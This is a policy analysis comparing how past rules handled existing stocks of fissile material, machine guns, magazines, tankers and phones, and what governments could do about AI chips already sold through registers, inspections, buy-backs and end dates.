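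Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt had held out for a mandate that explicitly included stockpiles, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states wanted to discuss only future production. *Fissile Materials* (1999), from the UN's disarmament research institute, cites estimates of 250 tonnes of plutonium and 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in stockpiles. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so the plutonium alone would be enough for about 31,000 bombs. Plutonium-239 also decays slowly, with a half-life of 24,000 years.

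Countries' positions have tended to follow the size of their stocks. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced that they no longer made fissile material for weapons, so a ban on new production would have required little change from them. Pakistan declared renewed opposition to the treaty in 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) Fact Sheet* (2023). Pakistan believes India has the larger stockpile and wants the treaty to cover past production. The Center also reports that China opposes limits on using existing material in weapons and worries about revealing how much it has.

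The committee that was supposed to negotiate the treaty "never got off the ground", according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*. Even a treaty limited to new production would have to deal with existing stocks. A state with tonnes of plutonium would gain little from secretly making another 8 kilograms. UNIDIR's *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023) points out that inspectors might therefore have to change how much missing material they aim to detect, and how quickly, in states with uninspected stocks.

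A separate deal did reduce the stock. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russia's highly enriched uranium, diluted into reactor fuel, and deliveries finished in 2013. Russia was willing to sell because it was paid and had far more of the uranium than it needed.

### Machine guns

US law has required the registration of machine guns since 1934. *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*, a report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes two later changes. In 1968 Congress gave owners a 30-day amnesty to register any gun without penalty. After that, unregistered guns were contraband, and owners had to surrender them. In May 1986 Congress banned civilians from possessing machine guns, except those already legally owned.

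Civilians can still trade the older machine guns under ATF's *Transfer and possession of machine guns*. ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, must approve each change of owner in advance and then update the register.

The stock of machine guns available to civilians has hardly shrunk. Small Arms Review's *182,619* gives a count of 182,619. About ten years later, in February 2016, the number was 175,977, according to ATF figures published by The Truth About Guns, a firearms website. That is a fall of less than 4 per cent, and at that rate the number on the register would take almost two centuries to halve. *182,619* also estimates that about 250,000 were available in 1986, but the larger drop since then may partly reflect an error in that estimate.

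The Boise Gun Club says an M16 rifle that cost about $1,200 in 1986 sold for $25,000 to $40,000 in 2024, a seven- to twelvefold rise after inflation. A gun club's website is weak evidence for exact prices, but a large rise is plausible when supply is fixed. The register made the old guns traceable but left them in circulation, and their price is now too high for most people. The register does not cover machine guns that people make illegally, for example by fitting a conversion device to an ordinary pistol.

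### Large magazines

In September 1994 the United States banned new ammunition magazines holding more than 10 rounds and new semiautomatic guns that it defined as assault weapons. Guns and magazines made earlier were exempt. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), an evaluation for the US Justice Department, reports that to win votes, the drafters dropped a plan to register later sales of the exempted guns.

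Industry sources estimated that Americans had at least 25 million large-capacity gun magazines in 1995. The exemption also covered old magazines from abroad. Importers had permission to bring in 47 million of these, and by the end of 2000 they had brought in 4.8 million, almost a fifth of the 1995 estimate. They had to certify that each magazine predated the ban, but officials found this hard to check.

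Prices for large handgun magazines more than doubled between 1993 and 1995, then partly fell back. In Baltimore, guns with large magazines made up about 14 per cent of the guns police recovered from violent crimes before and after the 1994 US ban. In Milwaukee murder investigations, their share rose from 21 per cent in 1991–93 to 32 per cent in 1995–98. Koper and colleagues found no clear decline in criminal use in the four areas they studied and thought the huge stock of exempted magazines was a likely reason.

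The results for assault weapons were different. About 1.5 million of these were also exempt, but their share of gun crimes fell by 17 to 72 per cent in the six cities studied. One likely reason is that the guns cost much more than the magazines. A TEC-9 pistol cost about $260 before the ban and a large magazine for it about $16.50, so doubling both prices would discourage far more people from buying the gun than the magazine.

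The federal ban on high-capacity magazines may have started to affect the market only around the time it expired in September 2004, Koper suggested to the *Washington Post*. The share of guns seized in Virginia that had large magazines began to fall around 1998 and reached a low of 9 per cent in 2004, according to a *Post* analysis reported in IRE's *During federal gun ban, data show drop in high-capacity magazines*. Koper, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal Use of Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Semiautomatic Firearms*, found that high-capacity guns' share of guns used in crime had risen by 33 to 112 per cent since the ban expired, depending on the source of the data. This pattern suggests that the ban took several years to affect which guns were used in crime, though other changes in crime and policing could also have contributed.

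### Single-hull tankers

After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls and set retirement dates for existing ships. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) gives the schedule by size, age and year. For the largest single-hull ships, the age limit was 28 years in 1995 and fell to 23 by 2000. All other single-hull tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more had to stop regular trade in 2010, and ships with only a double bottom or double sides had until 2015.

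Officials had to close off several ways of delaying retirement. The law counted a ship's age from its last major conversion, so rebuilding an old tanker could lower its legal age. The U.S. Coast Guard proposed to clarify that a ship's original hull design determined its retirement date, so that owners could not gain five more years of service by adding only a double bottom. In 1999 Congress also barred the Coast Guard from spending money on extensions.

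Other countries adopted a separate schedule under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. It originally required owners to retire existing single-hull tankers or fit them with double hulls when the ships were 25 or 30 years old (Federal Register, 1995). Governments brought the dates forward after the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999, and again after the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. Japan's transport ministry forecast that an earlier version of the faster schedule would increase demand for new tanker capacity by 80 million tonnes by 2008 or 2010 and raise freight rates, according to MarineLink.

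There were a few thousand large tankers in 1990. As the last American deadline approached, *USA OPA 90*, from the ship insurer UK P&I Club, listed only 106 vessels worldwide that the deadline might affect, and 13 of those were exempt because they already had double hulls. Many of the tankers in use in 1990 would have reached the end of their working lives by then anyway. The schedule brought their retirement forward and prevented owners from keeping the last ones in service.

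### Mobile phones that report their location

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required mobile carriers to provide the locations of people calling the emergency services, but let the carriers choose how. Some used their own masts to measure phone signals, which worked with old phones. Others relied on location technology in the phone, so they had to get customers to replace old models. In 2000 the commission set those carriers a target of having the technology in 95 per cent of all phones on their networks by the end of 2005, according to the FCC's *Request for waiver of E911 Phase II regulations*.

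Sprint Nextel reached only 81 per cent, according to *Sprint, Alltel, USC fined for missed e911 deadline* (2007). Nextel had warned that most of its customers rarely replaced their phones, and rural carriers complained that many of their customers preferred powerful old analogue phones, RCR Wireless reported. Sprint Nextel also blamed a software fault in Motorola phones. *Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular E911 Cases Referred to FCC's Enforcement Bureau* (Kirby, 2007) reports that another carrier, U.S. Cellular, was not sure whether many of its customers' phones could report their location.

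The commission refused requests for more time from nine carriers, and Fierce Network's *FCC denies E911 extensions* reported that none had met the deadline. In August 2007 the commission proposed fines totalling $2.83 million for three of them, including $1.33 million for Sprint Nextel. Sprint Nextel had more than 40 million customers, so its fine came to less than 25 cents for each phone by which it had missed the target.

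Carriers still complied quickly. By January 2007, about 94.7 per cent of Sprint Nextel's customers had compliant phones, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911*. The share with old phones had therefore fallen from 19 to just over 5 per cent in about a year. Phone Scoop's *FCC Proposes Fines For E911 Failure* (2007) reports that Alltel and U.S. Cellular had passed 95 per cent by the time of the fines. The rule gave carriers a reason to press the slowest customers, but most people were replacing their phones every few years anyway.

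### Why some old stocks disappeared

| Equipment | Rule for old stock | Stock at start | Typical life | Register before the rule? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Disputed | 250 t plutonium, 1,700 t highly enriched uranium (1999 estimate) | Thousands of years or more | No complete international one | No treaty; large stocks remain |
| Machine guns | Registered exemption | About 250,000 | Many decades | Yes | About 176,000 in 2016; much higher prices |
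| Large magazines | Open exemption | At least 25 million | Decades | No | No clear fall in criminal use by 2003; possible later fall |
| Single-hull tankers | Retirement schedule | A few thousand large ships | 25–30 years | Yes | About 93 left near the 2015 deadline |
| Phones without location | Fleet target of 95% | Most phones in use in 2000 | A few years | Carriers knew their customers, but not always their phones | Slowest major carrier went from 81% to 94.7% in about a year |

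Only the tanker and phone rules set an end date for old equipment, and they were the only rules under which most of it disappeared. Both dates allowed at least most of a normal working life. Tanker owners had up to 25 years, and carriers had five years to replace phones that lasted two or three. A much earlier date would have forced owners to scrap far more working equipment and would probably have met stronger resistance.

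A short equipment life helps but isn't essential, since tankers last for decades. Having few owners isn't enough. Only nine states are thought to have nuclear weapons, but no government can compel them to give up their material. Tanker owners and phone carriers, by contrast, were companies that had to obey the law to keep doing business in the United States.

Registers gave governments information about existing equipment but did not remove it from use. The US machine-gun register has existed since 1934, and nearly all the guns on it in the mid-2000s were still registered ten years later. Ship registers mattered more because they recorded each tanker's age, which determined its retirement date. Ammunition magazines had no register, so American officials could not reliably tell one made in 1993 from one made abroad in 1996.

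Whether owners want the new version also makes a large difference. The gun laws made new equipment less capable than old, so owners who wanted a large magazine or a machine gun had good reason to keep the one they had. New phones were better than the ones they replaced. Double-hull tankers cost more to build, but owners had to replace their ageing ships anyway.

Finally, regulators could check tankers when they entered port to unload and phones when they connected to a carrier's network. Tankers and phones are of little use without that access, but owners never have to take a gun magazine anywhere that an official will see it.

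These five selected cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the tanker and phone rules had several at once. But they suggest that an exemption with no register and no end date can keep old equipment in use for many years.

### How AI chips compare

The dispute over fissile material is the closest precedent for negotiations between governments. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a treaty that covered only new chips would leave the United States with the largest ungoverned stock. China could object for the same reason that Pakistan objects to a fissile material treaty that covers only future production. But most AI chips will probably fail within ten years, whereas plutonium made in 1960 still works in a bomb. A chip treaty could therefore exempt existing chips temporarily without making the US advantage permanent, though better training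 methods could make those chips more dangerous in the meantime.

Governments have no register of AI chips like the one for machine guns. But chipmakers have sales records and serial numbers, and many data-centre chips hold a unique identity key, so a register would be technically easier to build than one for magazines. Old chips are unlikely to become as valuable as old machine guns, because they lose value quickly as faster chips arrive. Governance features on new chips would have to be very unpopular with buyers to reverse that.

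Gaming cards are most like large-capacity gun magazines, because they are numerous, fairly cheap and spread among millions of owners. Smuggled data-centre chips are just as hard to trace, although each costs much more. The imports of old magazines suggest a risk for any rule that exempts chips made before a certain date, because smugglers or foreign makers could pass off new chips as old ones unless officials could check when they were made. Nvidia's records would show when its chips were made, but officials might have to rely on China's assurances about chips made by Huawei.

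The chips in large data centres are more like tankers. Most belong to five American companies, which keep detailed accounts of this expensive equipment and expect to replace it. Chips also have much shorter lives than tankers, so a retirement date could come much sooner.

Chip owners would find a retirement date easier to evade than tanker owners did, because a chip can keep training models in a closed building without visiting a port or joining anyone else's network. They could also sell their chips abroad, much as single-hull tankers could trade elsewhere after the United States excluded them, until international rules also barred them. A retirement date in one country would therefore reduce the number of ungoverned chips there, but not necessarily worldwide.

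The phone rule is the closest to what governments could ask of cloud companies, which control the chips their customers use and could meet a target for their whole fleet. Governments would also have to persuade only five companies, whereas the carriers had to persuade millions of customers. If each of the five governed 95 per cent of its capacity, that would cover about 13.5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

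But a 95 per cent target suits phones better than chips. A phone that can't report its location endangers mainly the person carrying it, so each replacement helps, and the remaining 5 per cent pose no extra danger as a group. Ungoverned chips do, because they can be used together to train a model. Even if every chip owner in the world were subject to the target and met it, the remaining 5 per cent could still support several training runs the size of Grok 4's.

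## What can governments do about AI chips already sold?

Governments could probably count and register most of the AI chips already sold, because a few companies made them and a few own most of them. Removing those chips from ungoverned use would be slower and much more expensive. Buying back a million H100-equivalents, 5 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, might cost $12 billion to $22 billion at ordinary resale prices. Every option works least well on chips already hidden.

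### Counting the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, drawn from chip makers' records and any registers that governments already have. Makers could supply each chip's serial number and first buyer, and officials could ask that buyer where the chip is now. If the buyer had sold it, officials would ask the next owner, and so on.

Aarne and Petrie expect such a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, partly because export rules already require large owners to keep records. Replies from the five largest owners would cover about 14 million of the 20 million H100e, so most of the work would be tracing the rest.

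Tracing chips would cost little compared with their value. Even if it cost $50 a chip (an illustrative figure), that would be 0.2 per cent of the price of a $25,000 H100. Tracing 20 million chips at that rate would cost $1 billion.

A census would miss chips whose holders have a reason to lie. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could press companies to falsify records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data centres. They still think unaccounted-for compute could fall to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Smuggling makes this less reassuring, because the 660,000 H100e thought to have reached China illegally by the end of 2025 would be missing from the start, and data-centre chips are much easier to join into a training cluster than gaming cards. Chinese-made chips would be missing too, unless the Chinese government ran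 its own census and shared the results.

### Keeping a register

A census goes out of date as soon as owners sell, move or scrap their chips, so governments would need a register to keep it current. Yonadav Shavit, a PhD researcher at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners in 2023. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how one could work. Makers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are hard to remove. The register would link each number to an owner, record every sale, and note which chips were damaged or retired. A government agency is the most plausible keeper, according to the essay, but an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also run the register.

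Keeping the register accurate would take constant work. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, 20 million chips would have about 2.2 million failures a year. Many of those would need only a repair, but someone would have to update the register each time a technician replaced a chip.

Aarne and Petrie would register more than chips, and send inspectors to a random selection of entries of each kind:

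| Registered item | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| AI chip with a FlexHEG unit | The registered owner still has it and nobody has tampered with it |
| AI chip without one | The registered owner still has it and isn't using it in a powerful unregistered cluster |
| Data centre | It contains no unregistered AI clusters |
| Chip factory | Its production lines aren't making unregistered AI chips |
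| Some chipmaking machines | They are at the registered factory, on the registered line |

One proposal would set the performance threshold for registering data-centre chips fairly low. Registering an extra chip costs little, and it would let governments add stricter oversight later if weaker chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

The Chip Security Act would provide part of a register. The bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 would have required export licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip's location or user differed from the one on the licence. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of exported chips and require licence holders to supply the data for it, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. That record would leave out chips that stay in the United States, so American officials could end up knowing more about chips abroad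 than about those at home.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can test a register without visiting every chip. Suppose they draw 1 per cent of registered chips at random, and 500 of the registered chips are missing. By the same formula as for sampling new devices, the chance that they draw at least one of the missing chips is:

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> = 99.3 per cent

If only 50 registered chips are missing, randomly checking 1 per cent of the register has about a 40 per cent chance of revealing at least one. For a register of 20 million chips, that means 200,000 checks, a large job for any inspectorate. Larger gaps take far fewer checks to find. If 160,000 chips were missing, enough H100s for a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 370 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one.

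These figures apply only if inspectors sample individual chips. Picking 1 per cent of data centres and checking every chip inside would be cheaper. But if all 500 missing chips belonged to one data centre, inspectors would have a 1 per cent chance of discovering the gap.

Random checks show whether owners still have the chips they registered. Unregistered chips can't be selected for these checks, so finding them depends on searching data centres and on intelligence work.

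Inspectors would have to make some visits with little or no warning, as Rehman notes happens in nuclear inspections. Otherwise, an owner could borrow chips to fill the gaps in its racks. Inspectors could guard against copied labels by having a chip sign a message with its identity key, if it has one.

If innocent mistakes affected half a per cent of 20 million entries, 100,000 chips would appear to be missing, and inspectors would find gaps in almost any large sample. They would need to look for owners with unusually large gaps, and give owners time to explain.

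Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were being used for. Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save snapshots of a model during training, which a regulator would compare with the developer's declared training run. Asterisk notes that parts of this method are still open research problems and that the method might leak trade secrets. It suggests a simpler step, in which data centres report large training runs and check their customers' identities, as banks do. Neither duty requires new chip features, so governments could apply both to chips already sold immediately.

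### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Software can do some of an inspector's work from a distance. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses a small program on each server to report which chips are installed, how busy they are, how much power they draw and whether they are faulty. Nvidia's technical description says that the program is open source and cannot change the server's settings. The service also checks each chip's integrity, a process called attestation:

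1. The chip produces measurements of its firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip.
2. The program sends them to a verification service that Nvidia runs.
3. The service compares them with the values expected from a genuine, unaltered chip.
4. The owner sees whether the chip passed. The check runs daily or on demand.

Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips, but attestation does not work on Hopper, so owners could list their Hoppers in the system without it being able to confirm that the chips were genuine. This is a serious limit for legacy chips. Huang counted 4 million Hoppers shipped outside China by October 2025, and these accounted for about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of that year.

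Nvidia says the tool covers 100,000 or more GPUs. That would be about 0.5 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 if all the GPUs were H100s, and about 1.25 per cent if all were B300s. The true share is probably lower, because the world's stock grew throughout 2026.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use its verification software, previously opt-in, to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips covered and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. It is also unclear whether BIS will receive data outside its audits.

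For legacy chips, the most important missing detail is whether the requirement covers a neocloud's whole fleet or only new orders. Voltgrid News describes it as a condition of buying. Nvidia could refuse to supply a neocloud that left out its older chips, but this threat would have little effect on a company that has stopped ordering.

Voltgrid News also reports a CSET estimate that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A chip could therefore move between two companies in the same city and still pass a location check. A well-resourced owner might also fake a chip's location. Fleet Intelligence could help an inspector decide where to go, but someone would still have to check inside the building.

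### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Inspection is easier when the chips are in fewer places. Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement in 2025 that would move every large AI cluster into a monitored data centre. Barnett summarises its main terms:

- States ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- Owners bring all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and only those sites receive new chips.
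- Monitoring mechanisms check that nobody uses the chips for banned training or tampers with them.
- States restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on distributed training.
- Each state enforces these rules at home and lets other states verify that it does.

Companies could keep running existing models, and some small or narrow training runs would remain legal, so monitors would have to tell training from ordinary use, ideally without seeing much of the owner's work.

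The limit on cluster size determines how much the agreement could miss. The table shows what one cluster just below the limit could train in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, using 16-bit operations.

| Largest unmonitored cluster | Training in one year | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 6% |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 60% |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 6 times |

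If training methods improved sixfold in a year, a limit of 1,000 H100s would soon allow an owner to train the equivalent of several GPT-4s. A limit of 100 would be safer but would also cover many universities and small companies. The limit would have to count all the chips an owner controlled, so that owners couldn't avoid it by splitting up a large cluster.

The largest companies would hardly have to move anything, because the monitors could go to their existing data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras there to show whether anyone opened or removed the servers. The cameras would have to be placed so that they revealed nothing about the computations.

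Moving scattered chips would be harder. A million H100s would need about 1.7 gigawatts of power at their new sites, more than six times what a 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would use. Newly sold chips usually take three to six months to install, so a deadline much shorter than that would force many owners to switch their chips off while they waited for space. A longer deadline would give dishonest owners more time to hide their chips.

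Consolidation would miss clusters in hidden sites and in countries outside the agreement. Barnett also warns that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, states would have to consolidate even the small clusters able to run it, which might be prohibitively difficult.

### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

Companies that follow the rules would bear much of the administrative burden. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers there, who had already passed background checks, now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November licence rules. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Governments could encourage owners to join a register in the same way, by offering faster licences to those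 whose entries passed inspection.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected to tracking functions on security grounds, but its objection also concerns privacy, since attackers might learn where chips in sensitive government systems are. A register of serial numbers and owners avoids adding a function to the chip, but the register itself would be a target for theft. Officials could reduce the damage from a theft by listing military chips under the responsible agency instead of a building, though inspectors would still need the address before a visit.

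A state may refuse to give a rival a list of its chips. It could instead keep the list and give the rival a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the entry. Inspectors would then choose entries at random, and the state would reveal only those. With 370 checks on 20 million chips, the rival would see less than 0.002 per cent of the list. The fingerprints would stop the state from rewriting the list later, but would not prove that the list was complete.

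### Buying chips back

A government could instead pay owners to give up their ungoverned chips. The price would depend heavily on where the chips were. The table gives four prices for one million H100e, the first three based on Epoch AI's half-price figure for two-year-old chips.

| Basis for the price | Price per H100e | One million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Half of $25,000, a low estimate of an H100's price when new | $12,500 | $12.5 billion |
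| Half of the H100's release price of $34,000 | $17,000 | $17 billion |
| Half the release price, plus 30% to match the rise in rents in 2026 | $22,000 | $22 billion |
| H200s in mainland China, October 2026, including the server | $112,500 | $113 billion |

The first three figures are rough. The oldest H100s are four years old, which should lower their price, but the chip shortage raises it. An order for a million chips would push prices up further. Owners would also offer their least reliable chips first, so the buyer would have to test each one.

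A buy-back would achieve little for its cost while ungoverned chips were still on sale, because owners could spend the payment on more of them. If companies bought about 33 million H100e in 2026, as the recent growth rate implies, they added a million to the stock every 11 days. Bringing a hardware requirement forward by two weeks would therefore keep more ungoverned compute off the market than a $17 billion buy-back would remove.

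A voluntary buy-back gives a registered owner little reason to hide chips, though an owner who expects a better offer later might hold on to them. Buying all 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips at the mainland Chinese price would cost about $74 billion, reward the smugglers and encourage them to bring in more.

### Trade-in credits and end dates

With a trade-in credit, an owner who surrenders an old chip gets a discount on a governed one. At the electricity and chip prices used earlier, replacing an H100 with the same capacity in B200s costs about $13,000 more over five years than keeping it. Few owners would accept a smaller credit, and the credit would also have to match the old chip's resale price. A trade-in for a million H100e would therefore cost at least as much as a buy-back at ordinary resale prices. But the chip maker would gain a sale and might pay part of the cost, and the owner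 would keep the same computing capacity.

While new chips are scarce, an earlier place in the queue to buy them might do more than money to persuade owners to hand in old chips, at little cost to taxpayers. A scheme could also let owners keep a chip that its maker had upgraded. The maker could do this with a firmware update or, as Aarne and Petrie hope will be possible for some chips, by recalling the chip and fitting a FlexHEG unit.

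A fixed end date would make it illegal to use ungoverned chips in large clusters after a certain day. Owners could still run them in small clusters or sell them to someone who would. The ban would cost the government little beyond enforcement, and the owners would bear the loss. Five years' notice would make that loss much smaller, because most of these chips would have failed by then if they last five years on average.

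| Option | Cost to government for one million H100e | Incentive to hide chips |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-back | $12.5–22 billion outside China | Low for registered owners, unless they expect a better offer |
| Trade-in credit | At least $13 billion, less any share the maker pays | Lowest, since owners must come forward to get a new chip |
| End date | Mainly enforcement | Highest, since declared chips lose much of their value |

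A government could reduce concealment by completing its register of chips before announcing an end date. If it announced the date first, owners who wanted to keep their chips would have good reason not to declare them. Once the register was complete, any chip that later disappeared would have a named owner who had to explain the loss. The government could then offer trade-in credits that shrank as the end date approached, so that owners gained nothing by waiting.

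### Verifying destruction

Any of these schemes would fail if legacy chips just moved to another owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed FlexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and governments could apply the same rule to legacy chips that fail or that owners trade in.

Because chips do fail, a dishonest owner could hide working ones by reporting them as broken. If chips last five years on average, chips with about 5 million H100e of capacity would fail within three years of the end of 2025. If owners kept working chips with just 3.2 per cent of that capacity and reported them as broken, they would have 160,000 H100e, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

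Before destroying each chip, staff at the facility could match it to its entry in the register and have it sign a message. If a chip no longer worked, they would have to check its markings and perhaps examine the silicon to make sure it wasn't a cheaper part with a copied serial number. Representatives of rival states could watch, or test a random selection themselves. Transport, witnesses and tests would probably cost far more than the shredding, and owners would lose any income from selling parts.

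Destroying a chip is easier to verify than deleting a trained model. Barnett argues that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it, because the weights are so easy to copy. A shredded chip cannot be restored, but inspectors can confirm destruction only for the chips that owners hand over.
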